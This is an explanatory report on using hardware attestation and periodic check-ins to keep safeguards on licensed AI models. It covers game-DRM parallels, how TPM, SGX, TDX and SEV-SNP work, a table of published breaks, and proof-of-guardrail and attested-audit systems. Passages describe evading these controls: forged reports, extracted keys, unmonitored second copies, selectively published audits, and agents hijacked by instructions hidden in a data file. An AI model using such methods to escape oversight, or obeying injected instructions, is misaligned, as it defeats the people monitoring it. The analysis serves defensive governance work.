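In May 2013, Microsoft announced that its coming Xbox One console would have to connect once a day or its games would become unplayable. Game File, whose writer first got the 24-hour figure from the Xbox executive Phil Harrison, reports that Microsoft dropped the plan after a widespread backlash and before the console went on sale, so the check never locked anyone out. Microsoft also withdrew a feature that the daily check would have made possible, which was playing games bought on disc without putting the disc in the console.

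All three companies backed down, Ubisoft and EA after their customers had suffered from the failures. Only EA argued that its game needed the company's servers to work, and that argument matters more to AI developers than how often each machine had to connect.

### Permission and work

Some servers only grant permission to run a program that is already complete on the customer's machine. Removing the check leaves a working program. Other servers do part of the program's work, supplying something the customer's copy lacks. Cutting the connection then leaves the program incomplete, and anyone who wants the missing part has to rebuild it.

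The same game can have both permission checks and modes that depend on a server. Steam's *NBA 2K27* page lists three offline modes, Play Now, MyNBA and The W, and for those it mentions only a one-time connection at installation, which is a permission check. All other modes need a connection, including MyTEAM, where people collect cards of basketball stars and play against each other. The page doesn't describe the servers' role, but presumably they match opponents and keep track of who owns which cards. A pirate who removed every check would still have no opponents and no collection that anyone else's game would recognise. The extras in the game's Ultra Edition, such as virtual currency and player cards, are nearly all for the connected modes, which may partly explain why 2K could do without Denuvo.

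*SimCity* shows that a company can overstate how much work its server does. The servers stored saved games and coordinated neighbouring cities owned by different players, and Maxis's engineers said the offline mode took more than six months to build. But the player's own computer ran most of each city's simulation. Finding out what a server contributes requires disconnecting it and seeing what still works.

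By this test, a hosted AI model does all its work on the server, since the user has no weights. At the other extreme, a licensed model's complete weights are on the customer's machine, and a check-in only grants permission. The example in RFC 9334, where a server releases a decryption key after a successful attestation, falls between the two. Once the key arrives, the machine has everything it needs to run the model, and the developer has to rely on the hardware to stop the operator from copying the key or the decrypted weights. Sending a new key every two weeks helps only if the machine discards the old key and everything it unlocked.

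A developer could go further and keep part of the model on its own server, so that every answer depends on that server. The model would then stop working whenever the network failed, and some form of the customer's data would leave the customer's site. Customers who want AI on their own premises are often trying to avoid both problems.

To protect a safeguard, the server's work must also be hard to separate from it. If the developer's server only filters harmful requests, an operator can disconnect it and still have a working model. But if the same server filters each request and then computes part of the answer, the operator can't remove the filter without losing the answers.

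### How often to check

Even a check-in that only grants permission can be more useful to an AI developer than to a game publisher. People stop playing games all the time, so a publisher learns almost nothing when one copy stops contacting its server. A developer with 10,000 licensed sites knows which machines should report and can investigate any that don't.

With T days between check-ins and G days of grace, an operator who removes the safeguards and goes silent can escape notice for at most T + G days. The average is shorter. If the operator tampers at a random moment, the next check-in is due T/2 days later on average, so

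average time to notice = T/2 + G

Shorter intervals also produce more false alarms. If 0.1% of check-ins fail for innocent reasons, such as a network fault, then N sites can expect this many false failures a year:

N × (365 ÷ T) × 0.001

The table applies these formulas to an invented case with 10,000 sites and three days of grace.

| Days between check-ins | Average days to notice | Longest time in days | False failures a year |
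|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 3,650 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 10 | about 520 |
| 14 | 10 | 17 | about 260 |
| 30 | 18 | 33 | about 120 |

Moving from a 14-day interval to a daily one cuts the average delay by about two thirds but multiplies the false failures by 14. A single site would have a false failure about once in 38 years with 14-day checks and once in less than three years with daily checks. A customer may find that tolerable, but the developer has to deal with the failures from every site. If five of the 10,000 operators tampered in a given year, about one failure in 53 would be real with 14-day checks, and one in 731 with daily checks. Staff who investigate hundreds of network faults for every real case will probably stop looking carefully.

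Retries can remove most of these false alarms. Suppose a machine that misses a check-in tries again on each of the three days of grace, and its failures are independent. An innocent site would then cause a false alarm only if it failed four times in a row, which has a probability of 0.001⁴, or one in a trillion.

Real outages are correlated across sites. If the verifier itself goes down for two days, all 10,000 sites miss a check under a daily schedule, and about 1,400 miss one under a 14-day schedule. A three-day grace period lets all of them keep running and report when the verifier comes back, but without one they stop, as Ubisoft's games did.

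A daily check with three days of grace reveals a silent operator after 3.5 days on average, compared with 7 for a 14-day check with no grace period. It also tolerates a two-day outage that would shut down about 1,400 sites under the 14-day schedule. According to VGC, the tokens in the 2K games had no grace period after the 14 days.

Even a fast alarm has limited value if the harm happens first. Someone who removes a model's safeguards to get help with one dangerous task may need only an afternoon.

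### When the answers are forged

This arithmetic applies only if the operator of an altered machine stops sending reports. An operator who can forge reports that match the expected values can keep sending them on time, and the verifier will keep renewing the machine's permission. The alteration could then go unnoticed indefinitely, whether the machine reports every month or every minute.

It may seem that frequent checks would eventually catch a forger by chance. If each check had an independent probability p of exposing the altered machine, the probability of catching it within n checks would be

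1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that one check catches the operator, is 5%, checks every 14 days would catch the operator about 74% of the time over a year, and daily checks almost certainly would. With a perfect forgery, p is zero and no number of checks would catch the operator. These calculations also assume that the checks are independent, which is doubtful when the forgery is imperfect. The verifier looks for the same measurement each time, so a method that produces an acceptable answer on Monday will probably produce one on Tuesday.

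The 2K tokens avoid part of this problem because the server creates the tokens, which must be unforgeable, and can check its own sales records first. In a safety check-in, the operator's machine reports which software and weights it has loaded, and the developer has no independent record of what is running there. If the developer copied the 2K design, it could issue unforgeable permissions based on reports that the operator had forged. Its trust in those reports would depend on the signing key inside the operator's machine.

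## How hardware attestation works and how it has failed

If the signing key is a file on the operator's computer, the operator can copy it and sign whatever the verifier expects. Hiding the key inside a program protects it only for a while, because the operator controls everything the program runs on, as buyers of Denuvo games did. Chip designers therefore moved the key into hardware that can sign with it but has no command for reading it out.

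The hardware also has to restrict what it signs, because otherwise an operator could send it a false measurement to sign. A TPM signs the contents of its own registers, small stores inside the chip that software can add to but can't overwrite. A processor with Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) measures a protected program itself and writes the report. In both designs, software can request a report and supply a nonce but can't rewrite the measurements.

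### The chain from factory to verifier

The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that this secret certifies a separate attestation key, which signs the reports. *SGX TCB Recovery* (Anati, 2016) describes Intel's early version, in which the processor signs a certificate with its built-in key, an Intel server checks it, and the processor registers a new public key for attestation. Because the two keys are separate, Intel can replace a leaked attestation key without replacing the chip, as long as the built-in key is still secret.

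Anyone can generate a key and sign a report with it, so the verifier also needs evidence that the key belongs to a real chip. To get this evidence, the verifier follows a chain of certificates up to one that the manufacturer issued. According to Gloria Z, anyone with access to a manufacturer's certifying keys could in principle produce valid reports for any measurement without a chip. In *Attestation Capabilities of Trusted Execution Environments in the Wild*, Christer and Rezabek assume that the manufacturer is fully trustworthy.

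Signatures differ in how much they reveal about the signer. Intel's original scheme for SGX hid which chip had signed, to protect the privacy of people using SGX at home. An AI developer would want to identify the chip, so that it could list the chips in each customer's servers and reject reports from any others. AMD's reports can include a unique chip identifier, which would make this possible. To forge a report, an operator would then need to extract a key from its own server, because a key from any other chip would be rejected.

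The measurements build up as the computer starts. A TPM register begins at a known value, usually zero. As each piece of software measures the next, the TPM combines the new measurement with what the register already holds:

new value = hash(old value, next component)

For a computer that loads its firmware, then a boot loader, then an operating system, this gives

r₁ = hash(0, firmware)
r₂ = hash(r₁, boot loader)
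r₃ = hash(r₂, operating system)

A single register can summarise any number of components this way. If someone changes the boot loader, both r₂ and r₃ change. The altered boot loader could report a false measurement of the operating system it loads next, but it can't remove its own measurement from r₂, because the TPM has no command for setting this register to a chosen value. To produce the expected r₃, it would need an input that hashes to that value. With a 256-bit hash, finding one by trial takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make.

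Nothing measures the first piece of code before it runs, so manufacturers often put it in permanent memory on the chip.

The signed report contains the final measurements, the nonce and the version numbers of the chip's firmware. The verifier checks those version numbers against data from the manufacturer, which shows which versions have all the current fixes and which certificates the manufacturer has revoked. Intel's data expires 30 days after download, according to an Intel setup guide, so a verifier has to fetch a new copy at least that often.

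### What each system measures

Some TPMs are separate chips, while others are programs that run in a protected part of the main processor. A TPM report can show that a server loaded an approved operating system, but a TPM doesn't isolate running programs from each other. Its registers also contain nothing about an AI model unless someone configures the operating system to measure the model.

SGX covers much less of the machine. Intel introduced it in 2015 to protect part of a single program, called an enclave, in encrypted memory. Christer and Rezabek explain that the measurement covers the enclave's initial contents, along with the memory location and security settings of each piece. A second register identifies the enclave's author. SGX leaves out the operating system because the enclave is supposed to stay safe even if the operating system is hostile. The verifier therefore has less software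 to check, but early versions of SGX offered little memory and needed specially written programs, so they were poorly suited to large AI models.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A developer could put the model, its filter and the software that connects them in one virtual machine and have the hardware measure its starting contents. TDX also has registers that software can extend while the machine is running, with the same kind of formula as a TPM. SEV-SNP measures the virtual machine only at launch, but its report has a field where software can put other data.

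A large model's weights usually load after the virtual machine has started, so a program inside the machine has to hash them and add the result to a TDX register or to the free field in an SEV-SNP report. The hardware confirms that the approved program was there at launch, and the developer trusts that program to hash the weights correctly.

TDX also depends on SGX. An SGX enclave signs the reports for TDX machines, so a leaked SGX key can undermine the newer system as well.

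Leading AI models run mostly on graphics chips, which have their own memory that the processor doesn't protect. NVIDIA's H100, a graphics chip for data centres, has a confidential computing mode with a separate attestation chain. Each chip has its own identity and attestation key, and a protected part of the chip measures its firmware. Gloria Z describes how software in the protected virtual machine can fetch the graphics chip's attestation report, set up an encrypted link to the chip, and send the report to the verifier together with the processor's. The NVIDIA report shows that a genuine chip is running known firmware, but it doesn't identify the AI model, so the developer still depends on the processor's report for that.

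### The public record

Researchers have undermined all of these systems at least once. The table lists the best-known cases and those made public in 2026.

| Made public | Break | Assurance lost | Access and cost | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | ROCA | Secrecy of keys generated by Infineon chips, including many TPMs | The public key, plus up to about $40,000 of computing for a common key length | New firmware, after which owners had to replace their keys |
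| August 2018 | Foreshadow | Secrecy of SGX enclaves and attestation keys | Software on the machine | Processor updates and new attestation keys |
| November 2019 | TPM-FAIL | Secrecy of signing keys in some Intel and STMicroelectronics TPMs | Software on the machine, or a network connection in one test | Corrected firmware |
| June 2020 | SGAxe | Secrecy of attestation keys on SGX machines that Intel still trusted | Software on the machine | Processor updates and new attestation keys |
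| August 2022 | ÆPIC Leak | Secrecy of SGX enclaves and their signing keys | Control of an inexpensive PC | Processor updates, enforced from November 2022 |
| April 2023 | faulTPM | Secrets in the TPM built into some AMD processors | A few hours with the machine and about $200 | AMD said such physical attacks were usually out of scope |
| February 2025 | AMD flaw found by Google | Protection of virtual machines under SEV-SNP | Administrator access | Updates that show up in attestation reports |
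| September 2025 | Battering RAM | Protection of SGX and SEV-SNP memory | Physical access and under $50 | Out of scope |
| October 2025 | WireTap | Secrecy of an SGX attestation key on a fully trusted machine | Physical access and about $1,000 | Out of scope |
| October 2025 | TEE.fail | Genuineness of TDX, SEV-SNP and NVIDIA reports | Physical access and under $1,000 | Out of scope |
| March 2026 | Gemini Lake key claim | Secrecy of a key that protects SGX keys on some low-cost Intel chips | Physical access to a machine without current fixes | Changes to Intel's attestation service for those chips |
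| April 2026 | Fabricked | Protection of SEV-SNP memory and genuineness of its reports | Administrator access | Firmware updates |
| August 2026 | AMD security processor flaw | Control of the component that signs SEV-SNP reports | Physical access | Out of scope, but AMD released updates |

The table omits many other breaks. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk also lists Downfall and CacheWarp in 2023 and TDXdown and Heckler in 2024. CacheWarp was the first attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection through software alone. Most of the table's recent entries required physical access, but that doesn't mean software attacks have stopped.

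For a safety check-in, the worst breaks expose an attestation key or otherwise let someone forge reports. WireTap let ordinary machines pass as genuine SGX hardware, its researchers told The Hacker News (2025). TEE.fail used keys from Intel and AMD processors to defeat NVIDIA's protection too, so that AI software could run without a TEE and still pass the checks, The Hacker News reported.

The Hacker News also reported that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack might leave no evidence.

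Unlike game crackers, the academics who found most of these flaws told the manufacturers months before publishing, so the manufacturers could prepare fixes before the public knew. Operators who want to deceive a verifier have no reason to report the flaws they find, so the table may be incomplete.

### Flaws that updates can fix

After most successful software attacks, the manufacturer updated the processor's firmware and raised its version number. Each attestation report includes that number, so a verifier can refuse machines without the fix. After Google's 2025 finding, for example, AMD noted that a protected virtual machine could check the report to see whether its host had the update.

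The response to Fabricked, a flaw that let a dishonest cloud host forge attestation reports without touching the hardware, shows how well a vendor can handle such a failure. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that researchers from ETH Zurich told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) dates the fixes for its main server processors to between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and gives the minimum version that verifiers should look for in a report. AMD published the advisory on 14 April 2026, 120 days after the last of those fixes.

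AMD supplies the fix to computer manufacturers, who build it into an update for each model, but the fix doesn't reach a machine until its owner installs that update. Fixes for TPMs are similarly delayed. TechSpot reports that two flaws in AMD's TPM software came from reference code published for the whole industry, and that corrected code had been available for months before AMD's bulletin.

An honest company may delay updates because they interrupt its work, while a dishonest operator can avoid them on purpose or look for a vulnerable machine that the verifier still accepts. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* (sgx.fail), a survey of SGX breaks, describes buying an inexpensive PC that was vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak and still passed attestation. A verifier that accepts many kinds of hardware is therefore only as secure as the weakest kind it accepts. AI developers have an advantage here over film studios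 and game publishers because they could limit approval to a few server models.

### Flaws that need new hardware

Updates haven't fixed the weaknesses used in the physical attacks of autumn 2025. In a technical paper, Intel (2026) promises that its memory protection will keep data secret against software attacks, detect changes and stop attackers from replacing new data with old. Against physical attacks, Intel promises only partial secrecy. A stronger mode adds partial protection against changes, but neither mode prevents the replacement of new data with old.

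This is partly the result of a trade-off between stronger encryption and speed. Early SGX processors protected at most 256 megabytes of memory, so they could use stronger encryption. Today's servers have to protect terabytes, including very large AI models, and the stronger method would slow them down too much. TEE.fail suggests software changes that would reduce the risk, but The Hacker News reported that these would probably be expensive. A complete solution would need processors with a different kind of memory protection.

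Old flaws can also weaken hardware that is already in use. In March 2026 a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies posted that he had extracted a key from Intel's Gemini Lake, a family of low-cost chips. Intel (2026) responded that the work built on flaws from as far back as 2017, and that the researcher's test machines lacked the fixes it had already issued. The extracted key decrypts an individual chip's SGX key, but its name, the Global Wrapping Key, suggests that many chips share it. If so, extracting it is closer to the "break once, break everywhere" problem that Biddle and colleagues described than extracting a key from one server would be. Intel said that TDX was unaffected, and AI developers are unlikely to approve Gemini Lake machines for leading models.

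### How long recovery takes

When a flaw makes old reports unreliable, Intel starts what it calls a recovery. It releases a fix, issues new certificates and updates its published list so that verifiers can reject machines without the fix. ÆPIC Leak is the clearest public example of how long this takes, because the flaw affected a running service.

Secret Network is a blockchain (a shared record of transactions) that uses SGX to keep users' transactions private. Every computer that runs the network stores the same master key in an enclave. Researchers had told Intel about the flaw in December 2021, and it became public on 9 August 2022. Unpatched machines could still pass attestation after that because Intel had scheduled its recovery for 7 March 2023 to give companies time to update.

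The survey team realised the flaw could expose the master key and warned the network's developers on 1 October. Three days later the developers stopped all new machines from joining. Intel brought its recovery forward to 29 November, though updates for some popular servers and desktops were not due until January 2023.

Machines with a publicly known flaw could therefore join Secret Network for 56 days. Intel's recovery came 112 days after disclosure, instead of the 210 days originally scheduled. In those 112 days, a licensed AI model with a check-in every 14 days could have passed eight checks on a machine with the same flaw.

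The delay also caused damage that a later fix couldn't undo, because anyone who had obtained the master key could still decrypt every past transaction. The network's developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered before October were potentially vulnerable, but the survey noted that this estimate left out anyone who had deliberately avoided leaving a trace. An AI developer would have the same problem if an operator used a flaw to copy decrypted weights.

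After a key leaks, the time for which it remains useful has three parts:

time the key works = time to discover the leak + time for the maker to change its list + time for the verifier to get the new list

The last part should take no more than a month if the verifier follows Intel's 30-day limit. The middle part depends on the manufacturer and took months in 2022. The time to discover the leak has no upper limit, since an operator who has extracted a key can keep quiet about it.

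Intel says in its guidance on SGX attestation that immediately marking machines as out of date could cut off a large percentage of a service's users. But the grace period it allows has grown. Fortanix, a company that sells confidential computing software, wrote that the valid versions of Intel's list used to be at most six weeks apart. For the March 2024 recovery, Intel kept an outdated list valid for up to six months after disclosure, and for the November 2024 recovery it allowed 12 months. A data centre could therefore have put off a security update for a year without its customers being able to tell.

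Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024, and Intel began numbering its recoveries. According to an Intel post, a verifier that requests the standard list during those 12 months may still get the older one, but it can request the newest list by number. An AI developer would have to do so and accept that some honest customers would fail their next check-in.

Physical attacks make recovery even harder. After TEE.fail, Elod asked on Intel's user forum what an owner should do once a TDX machine's certification key had leaked (*How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*). Elod also asked how long Intel would take to reject the old key, and whether an inspection and a physical lock could be part of the solution. Revoking the key and issuing a new one would help if the intruder no longer had access. But an operator who extracted the key still has the machine and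 could extract the new key the same way, so the developer would have to reject that machine permanently.

### Why makers exclude physical access

Intel said in response to WireTap that its threat model, the set of attacks a product is designed to withstand, excluded attackers with direct access to the hardware. It advised customers to keep servers in secure places and choose cloud providers with independent physical security. Intel repeated that such attacks were out of scope when it responded to *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD took the same position and planned no fix.

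This makes some sense for cloud computing, the main market for these products. Gloria Z explains that designers mainly aimed to stop people with privileged software access, such as system administrators. A cloud company may have many administrators who can log in to a server, but far fewer employees who can physically open one, and the company can watch those few with cameras and lock the machines in cages. A bank that rents such a server gets real protection against a dishonest administrator or an intruder on the network.

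Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejected the makers' defence and argued that enclaves are supposed to protect against this kind of access. His objection is reasonable, because companies sell TEEs as a way to use a cloud provider's machines without trusting the provider. If the protection depends on the provider's locks and guards, the customer still has to trust the provider. But a large cloud company would risk its business by tampering with customers' servers, so its locks and guards do give customers some protection.

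Physical security helps much less when the operator is the suspect. In a licensed deployment, the guards work for the operator and won't stop it from opening its own server. The hardware makers' advice to keep the machine somewhere secure assumes that the owner wants the protection to work.

Cost is unlikely to deter such an operator. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, while a server that can run a leading AI model costs many times more. The operator would also need someone with the right skills and would risk breaking its contract, and those are probably bigger obstacles.

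Manufacturers can change which attacks they protect against. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) described an attack that fell outside SEV-SNP's threat model because it required physical access. AMD had still released fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025, and a bit in the attestation report shows whether a machine supports them. AMD probably treated this attack differently from TEE.fail because it could fix the flaw with new firmware. The fixes are useful to an AI developer, but they provide no assurance that AMD will fix the next physical attack.

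### The 4K Blu-ray case

4K Blu-ray, the high-resolution film disc, combined copy protection with hardware attestation on PCs. Film companies didn't want buyers to copy the discs, and the licence for playing them on a PC required hardware-enforced protection for the video. According to a forum post by CyberLink, which makes the player PowerDVD, SGX was the only available option. A buyer needed a processor with SGX as well as the disc, a suitable drive and the software.

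CyberLink then had to decide which PCs to trust. The survey of SGX breaks found that computer makers took almost two months on average to release updates for major flaws, and some models never got one. Installing these updates is also awkward for ordinary users. If CyberLink had required them, many paying customers could not have watched their films, so PowerDVD accepted PCs with known flaws. The survey reports exploiting this by using attestation keys from an outdated PC to obtain keys for decrypting discs.

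A stricter policy would have reduced that risk, but it wouldn't have helped when Intel removed SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the 11th generation. gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (January 2022) reported that owners of the newer processors could not play the discs. Intel confirmed this in a support article, which gave no reason for dropping the feature. The breaks may have contributed, but they also mattered on servers, and Intel kept SGX on its Xeon server chips.

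CyberLink's *Why can’t I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* advises customers who want to watch the discs on a PC to keep using Intel processors from the 7th to the 10th generation. It also tells them to check that any Windows or Intel driver update still supports SGX before installing it. People who had bought the films legally thus had a reason to keep old hardware and delay updates, although attestation relies on current hardware and prompt updates.

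Servers can have a similar problem, even though Intel still supports SGX and TDX on them. After a processor's servicing period ends, Intel stops checking it for new flaws and no longer lets it pass attestation. A hospital running a licensed AI model on such a server would start to fail its check-ins, even if nobody had changed the model or its safeguards. The developer would have to make an exception for a machine that no longer gets security fixes, or tell the hospital to buy a new one.

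## What a passed check says about a model's safety

Suppose the hardware works exactly as its makers intended. Nobody has extracted a signing key, every chip has current firmware, and a licensed model's check-in has just passed. The developer might draw any of these conclusions:

- The machine loaded these weights.
- This filter ran on this answer.
- This model passed this test.
- This model is safe.

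If the machine measures the right things, attestation can support the claims about weights, filters and tests, but not the claim that the model is safe. Safety also depends on how good the filter and the test are, what people ask the model to do and which tools it can use.

| Claim | What the signed report has to cover | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The machine loaded these weights | A hash of the weights | The weights may produce harmful answers |
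| This filter ran on this answer | Hashes of the filter's code, the question and the answer | The filter may miss harmful answers |
| This model passed this test | Hashes of the weights and the test, plus the score | The test may miss dangerous behaviour |
| This model is safe | No known measurement would be enough | All of the above |

A hash identifies a file without describing what the file does. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, traces this point to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble about ordinary software. Someone who has only the hash of a secret program can confirm that a program with that hash is running, but has to trust the supplier about what it does. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a proposal to protect the software that passes requests between AI services, adds that a measurement identifies good code only if it leads back to source code that someone has audited and others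 can rebuild.

In a licensed deployment, a matching hash is quite informative to the developer, which trained the weights, but much less so to a regulator. Even the developer knows how the model behaves mainly from testing it, because nobody can read a large model's behaviour from its weights the way an auditor reads source code.

### Proving that a filter ran

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that a signed log showing the filter approved every request can look perfect even if the operator has swapped the model or disabled a safety filter. The signature is evidence only of which key the software held, not of what the software was.

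Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used a TEE to tie each answer to a filter. They were thinking of AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, which small developers offer to strangers online. The strangers can't see whether a developer really runs the filter it advertises, and the developer doesn't want to reveal how its agent works. The system deals with both problems:

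1. The TEE loads and measures an open-source filter, inside a wrapper program that handles every message to and from the agent.
2. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, so the measurement doesn't cover it.
3. A user asks a question, and the wrapper applies the filter as the agent produces its answer.
4. The TEE signs the measurement together with a hash of the question and answer.
5. The user checks the signature and compares both hashes with the expected values.

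The filter's code is public, so users can work out the expected measurement for themselves.

Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100. Verification detected the tampering every time.

Filtering and answering took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small server that could run the same agent without a TEE. The difference is only about $130 a month. The multiple is so high mainly because a Nitro Enclave has to hold the filter's whole software environment in memory, which requires a larger server. A machine that runs a leading AI model is already large and expensive, so the multiple for one would probably be much lower.

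The filter itself was a bigger weakness. Llama Guard 3, a small model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, caught 54% of the unsafe cases in a collection of real conversations. About 41% of the cases that it flagged were actually safe. If each unsafe request independently has a 46% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of k requests succeeds is

1 − 0.54^k

This is 84% for three requests and 95% for five. Every harmful answer that got through would come with valid proof that the filter had run.

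Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their proof as proof of safety. A dishonest developer can study the open-source filter and practise getting past it. In their example, a financial news agent presents a valid proof while misleading its users with false advice. The unmeasured agent could also bypass the filter if it could run commands inside the TEE, so they suggest letting developers add only text instructions.

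Their experiment was also limited because Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside service and the measured program only specified how to call it, so users had to trust that service to run the right model. An AI developer could avoid this by putting the whole filter inside the TEE on the customer's premises. The developer could also keep the filter's code secret, since it would do the checking itself.

### Proving a test result

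In the system that Schnabl and colleagues built, a TEE receives encrypted weights from a model's developer and an encrypted test from an auditor. Neither party sees the other's material, which also makes it harder for the developer to train the model for that test. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the weights, test code and test data to the score. When someone later uses the model, another TEE checks that the weights have the same hash and signs a statement linking the score to the user's question and the model's answer.

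Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, their compressed Llama model got 51.4% right, compared with 58.9% for an uncompressed version running on a graphics chip. On a safety benchmark, the compressed model gave toxic answers 2.4% of the time and the uncompressed one 2.6%. The compressed model was about 100 times slower, producing fewer than two tokens (word fragments) a second.

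At their prices, producing 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on the graphics chip, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $5.80 on an ordinary processor with a TEE. The headline figure of 21.7 times is therefore the increase from moving off the graphics chip to an ordinary processor. Adding the TEE roughly doubled the cost, to about 48 times the original.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) still uses a graphics chip, combining Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100. It attests "properties," which are statements that a particular operation turned certain inputs into a certain output. For a test, the inputs are the model and the questions, and the output is the score. For further training, the inputs include the original weights and the new training data, and the output is a new set of weights.

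A bank might want to train a licensed model on its own records. Training changes the weights, so the next check-in would fail even if the bank had done nothing wrong. With PAL*M, the bank could prove how it produced the new weights without revealing the records. The developer still wouldn't know how the training had changed the model's behavior, so it would need an attested safety test of the new version before accepting its hash.

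Here are the times for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model in the experiments, with the training and test data held in protected memory.

| Task | Time with TDX alone | Time with PAL*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | 268.3 minutes | 268.8 minutes | 0.2% |
| MMLU test | 7.73 minutes | 7.93 minutes | 3% |
| Single answer | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |
| Chat session with 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |

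Chantasantitam and colleagues report that overhead made up 46% to 66% of the total time for single answers and 4% to 11% for chat sessions, across three models. A 66% share means the task took almost three times as long. Most of the extra time was spent hashing the model, which took about 27 seconds whether the user asked one question or fifty.

A signed score can still mislead because, as Imamura notes, a developer can run many audits and publish only the favourable ones. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. After 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, and the TEE would correctly sign that result. Imamura proposes that whoever relies on the result specify the test settings in advance. They would also need to see every run, including the failures.

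### Changes after the measurement

Someone can compromise a device just after it passes a check, which *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) describes as a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Hashing the model before every answer would narrow this gap but would be slow. Llama-3.1-8B takes up only 15 gigabytes, but a one-terabyte model would take about half an hour to hash at the speed PAL*M achieved, although hashing several parts at once could reduce this. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that instead hashes the weights once at start-up and uses that measurement for every later answer.

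A single hash can be enough to identify the model if the weights stay in protected memory, which the operator can't access from outside, and the software there offers no way to change them. But if the approved software lets an administrator log in or load extra weights, the original hash may no longer identify the model answering questions.

Some tampering doesn't change the weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for how well models resist tampering, includes one type that alters a model's internal calculations while it runs. A hash of the weights can't detect this, so the developer also has to measure the program that runs the model and make sure it doesn't allow such changes.

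The same problem affects files that the program uses. Imamura points out that a software library on the machine can change while the application an auditor tested stays the same. Linux can partly address this by hashing files as programs open them and adding the hashes to a TPM or TDX register.

PAL*M does something similar for training data too large to fit in protected memory. It hashes each record when the training program reads it, so an operator can't show one dataset to the verifier and use another. Training programs read records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash. PAL*M therefore turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together:

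dataset hash = h(record 1) × h(record 2) × … × h(record n)

The product is the same in any order, but each record also includes its position in the dataset, so swapping two records changes the result. This took about 2.4 milliseconds per record, much less than the time needed to train on that record. On the shorter MMLU test, the same work raised PAL*M's share of the total time to 8–11%.

### Prompts, tools and hijacked agents

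The same weights can behave very differently with different instructions. An operator can add hidden instructions to every question, or connect the model to documents and tools that the developer has never seen. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signing the answers of online AI services, explicitly leaves out proof that no hidden prompts or document searches were used, and it doesn't prove which weights produced an answer.

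An attestation system can measure some of a model's input. *Trusted Model Environment* includes the operator's standing instructions in its attestation, and PAL*M can include the earlier part of a conversation. The verifier can then check that the instructions match a particular hash, but someone must still judge whether they are harmless.

Agents are harder to check because they read new material as they work. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents on shared supercomputers. An attacker hides instructions in a data file, and an agent with a valid login reads the file and follows them. The agent may then send confidential data to the attacker through its normal connection to a language model. It still passes checks of its identity and permissions, because both are genuine.

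Li and colleagues propose attesting the agent's behaviour instead. Their system, AEGIS, has a list of the files, network addresses and tools that each task requires. It collects signed records of what the agent does, compares them with the list and can stop the agent. In their experiments, AEGIS detected all four types of attack, usually in under a second, with no false alarms on the normal tasks they tried. The lists alone caught 75% of attacks, and a search for known attack patterns caught the rest.

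This could protect a bank from someone who hijacks its agent. It would be less useful against the bank itself, because Li and colleagues assume the defender controls the computers and the monitoring system. In a licensed deployment the operator, here the bank, controls both, so the developer would have to attest the monitor too. A list of permitted actions also wouldn't stop a model from writing dangerous advice in a file it is allowed to edit.

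### The unchecked second copy

An attestation report describes one machine. An operator could pass every check-in on that machine with accurate reports while running another copy of the model, without safeguards, on the machine next to it.

To rule this out, the developer would need evidence about all the operator's machines. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a method called compute accounting, in which chips produce signed receipts for their work. The verifier adds up the receipts and compares the total with what the chips could have done:

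unexplained capacity = total capacity − capacity covered by receipts

If an operator has 100 identical servers and its receipts cover 98% of their capacity for a year, the missing 2% is enough to run two servers all year. Receipts would therefore have to cover idle time too. The verifier must also know about every suitable chip, including any the operator rents elsewhere or hasn't declared.

For a licensed model, the developer can avoid much of the need to account for an operator's other servers by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to approved hardware. As long as the hardware works and no readable copy of the weights leaks, the operator can't run the model on unapproved servers. Preventing a second copy then depends on keeping the weights secret, which attestation helps with.

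This problem is decisive for an open-weight model. Everyone who downloads the model starts with a readable copy, so there is no key to withhold. The verifier would have to account for every computer that could run the model, including old ones that can't produce receipts. Better attestation on the official copy wouldn't help, because a person who wants to misuse the model can use another copy.

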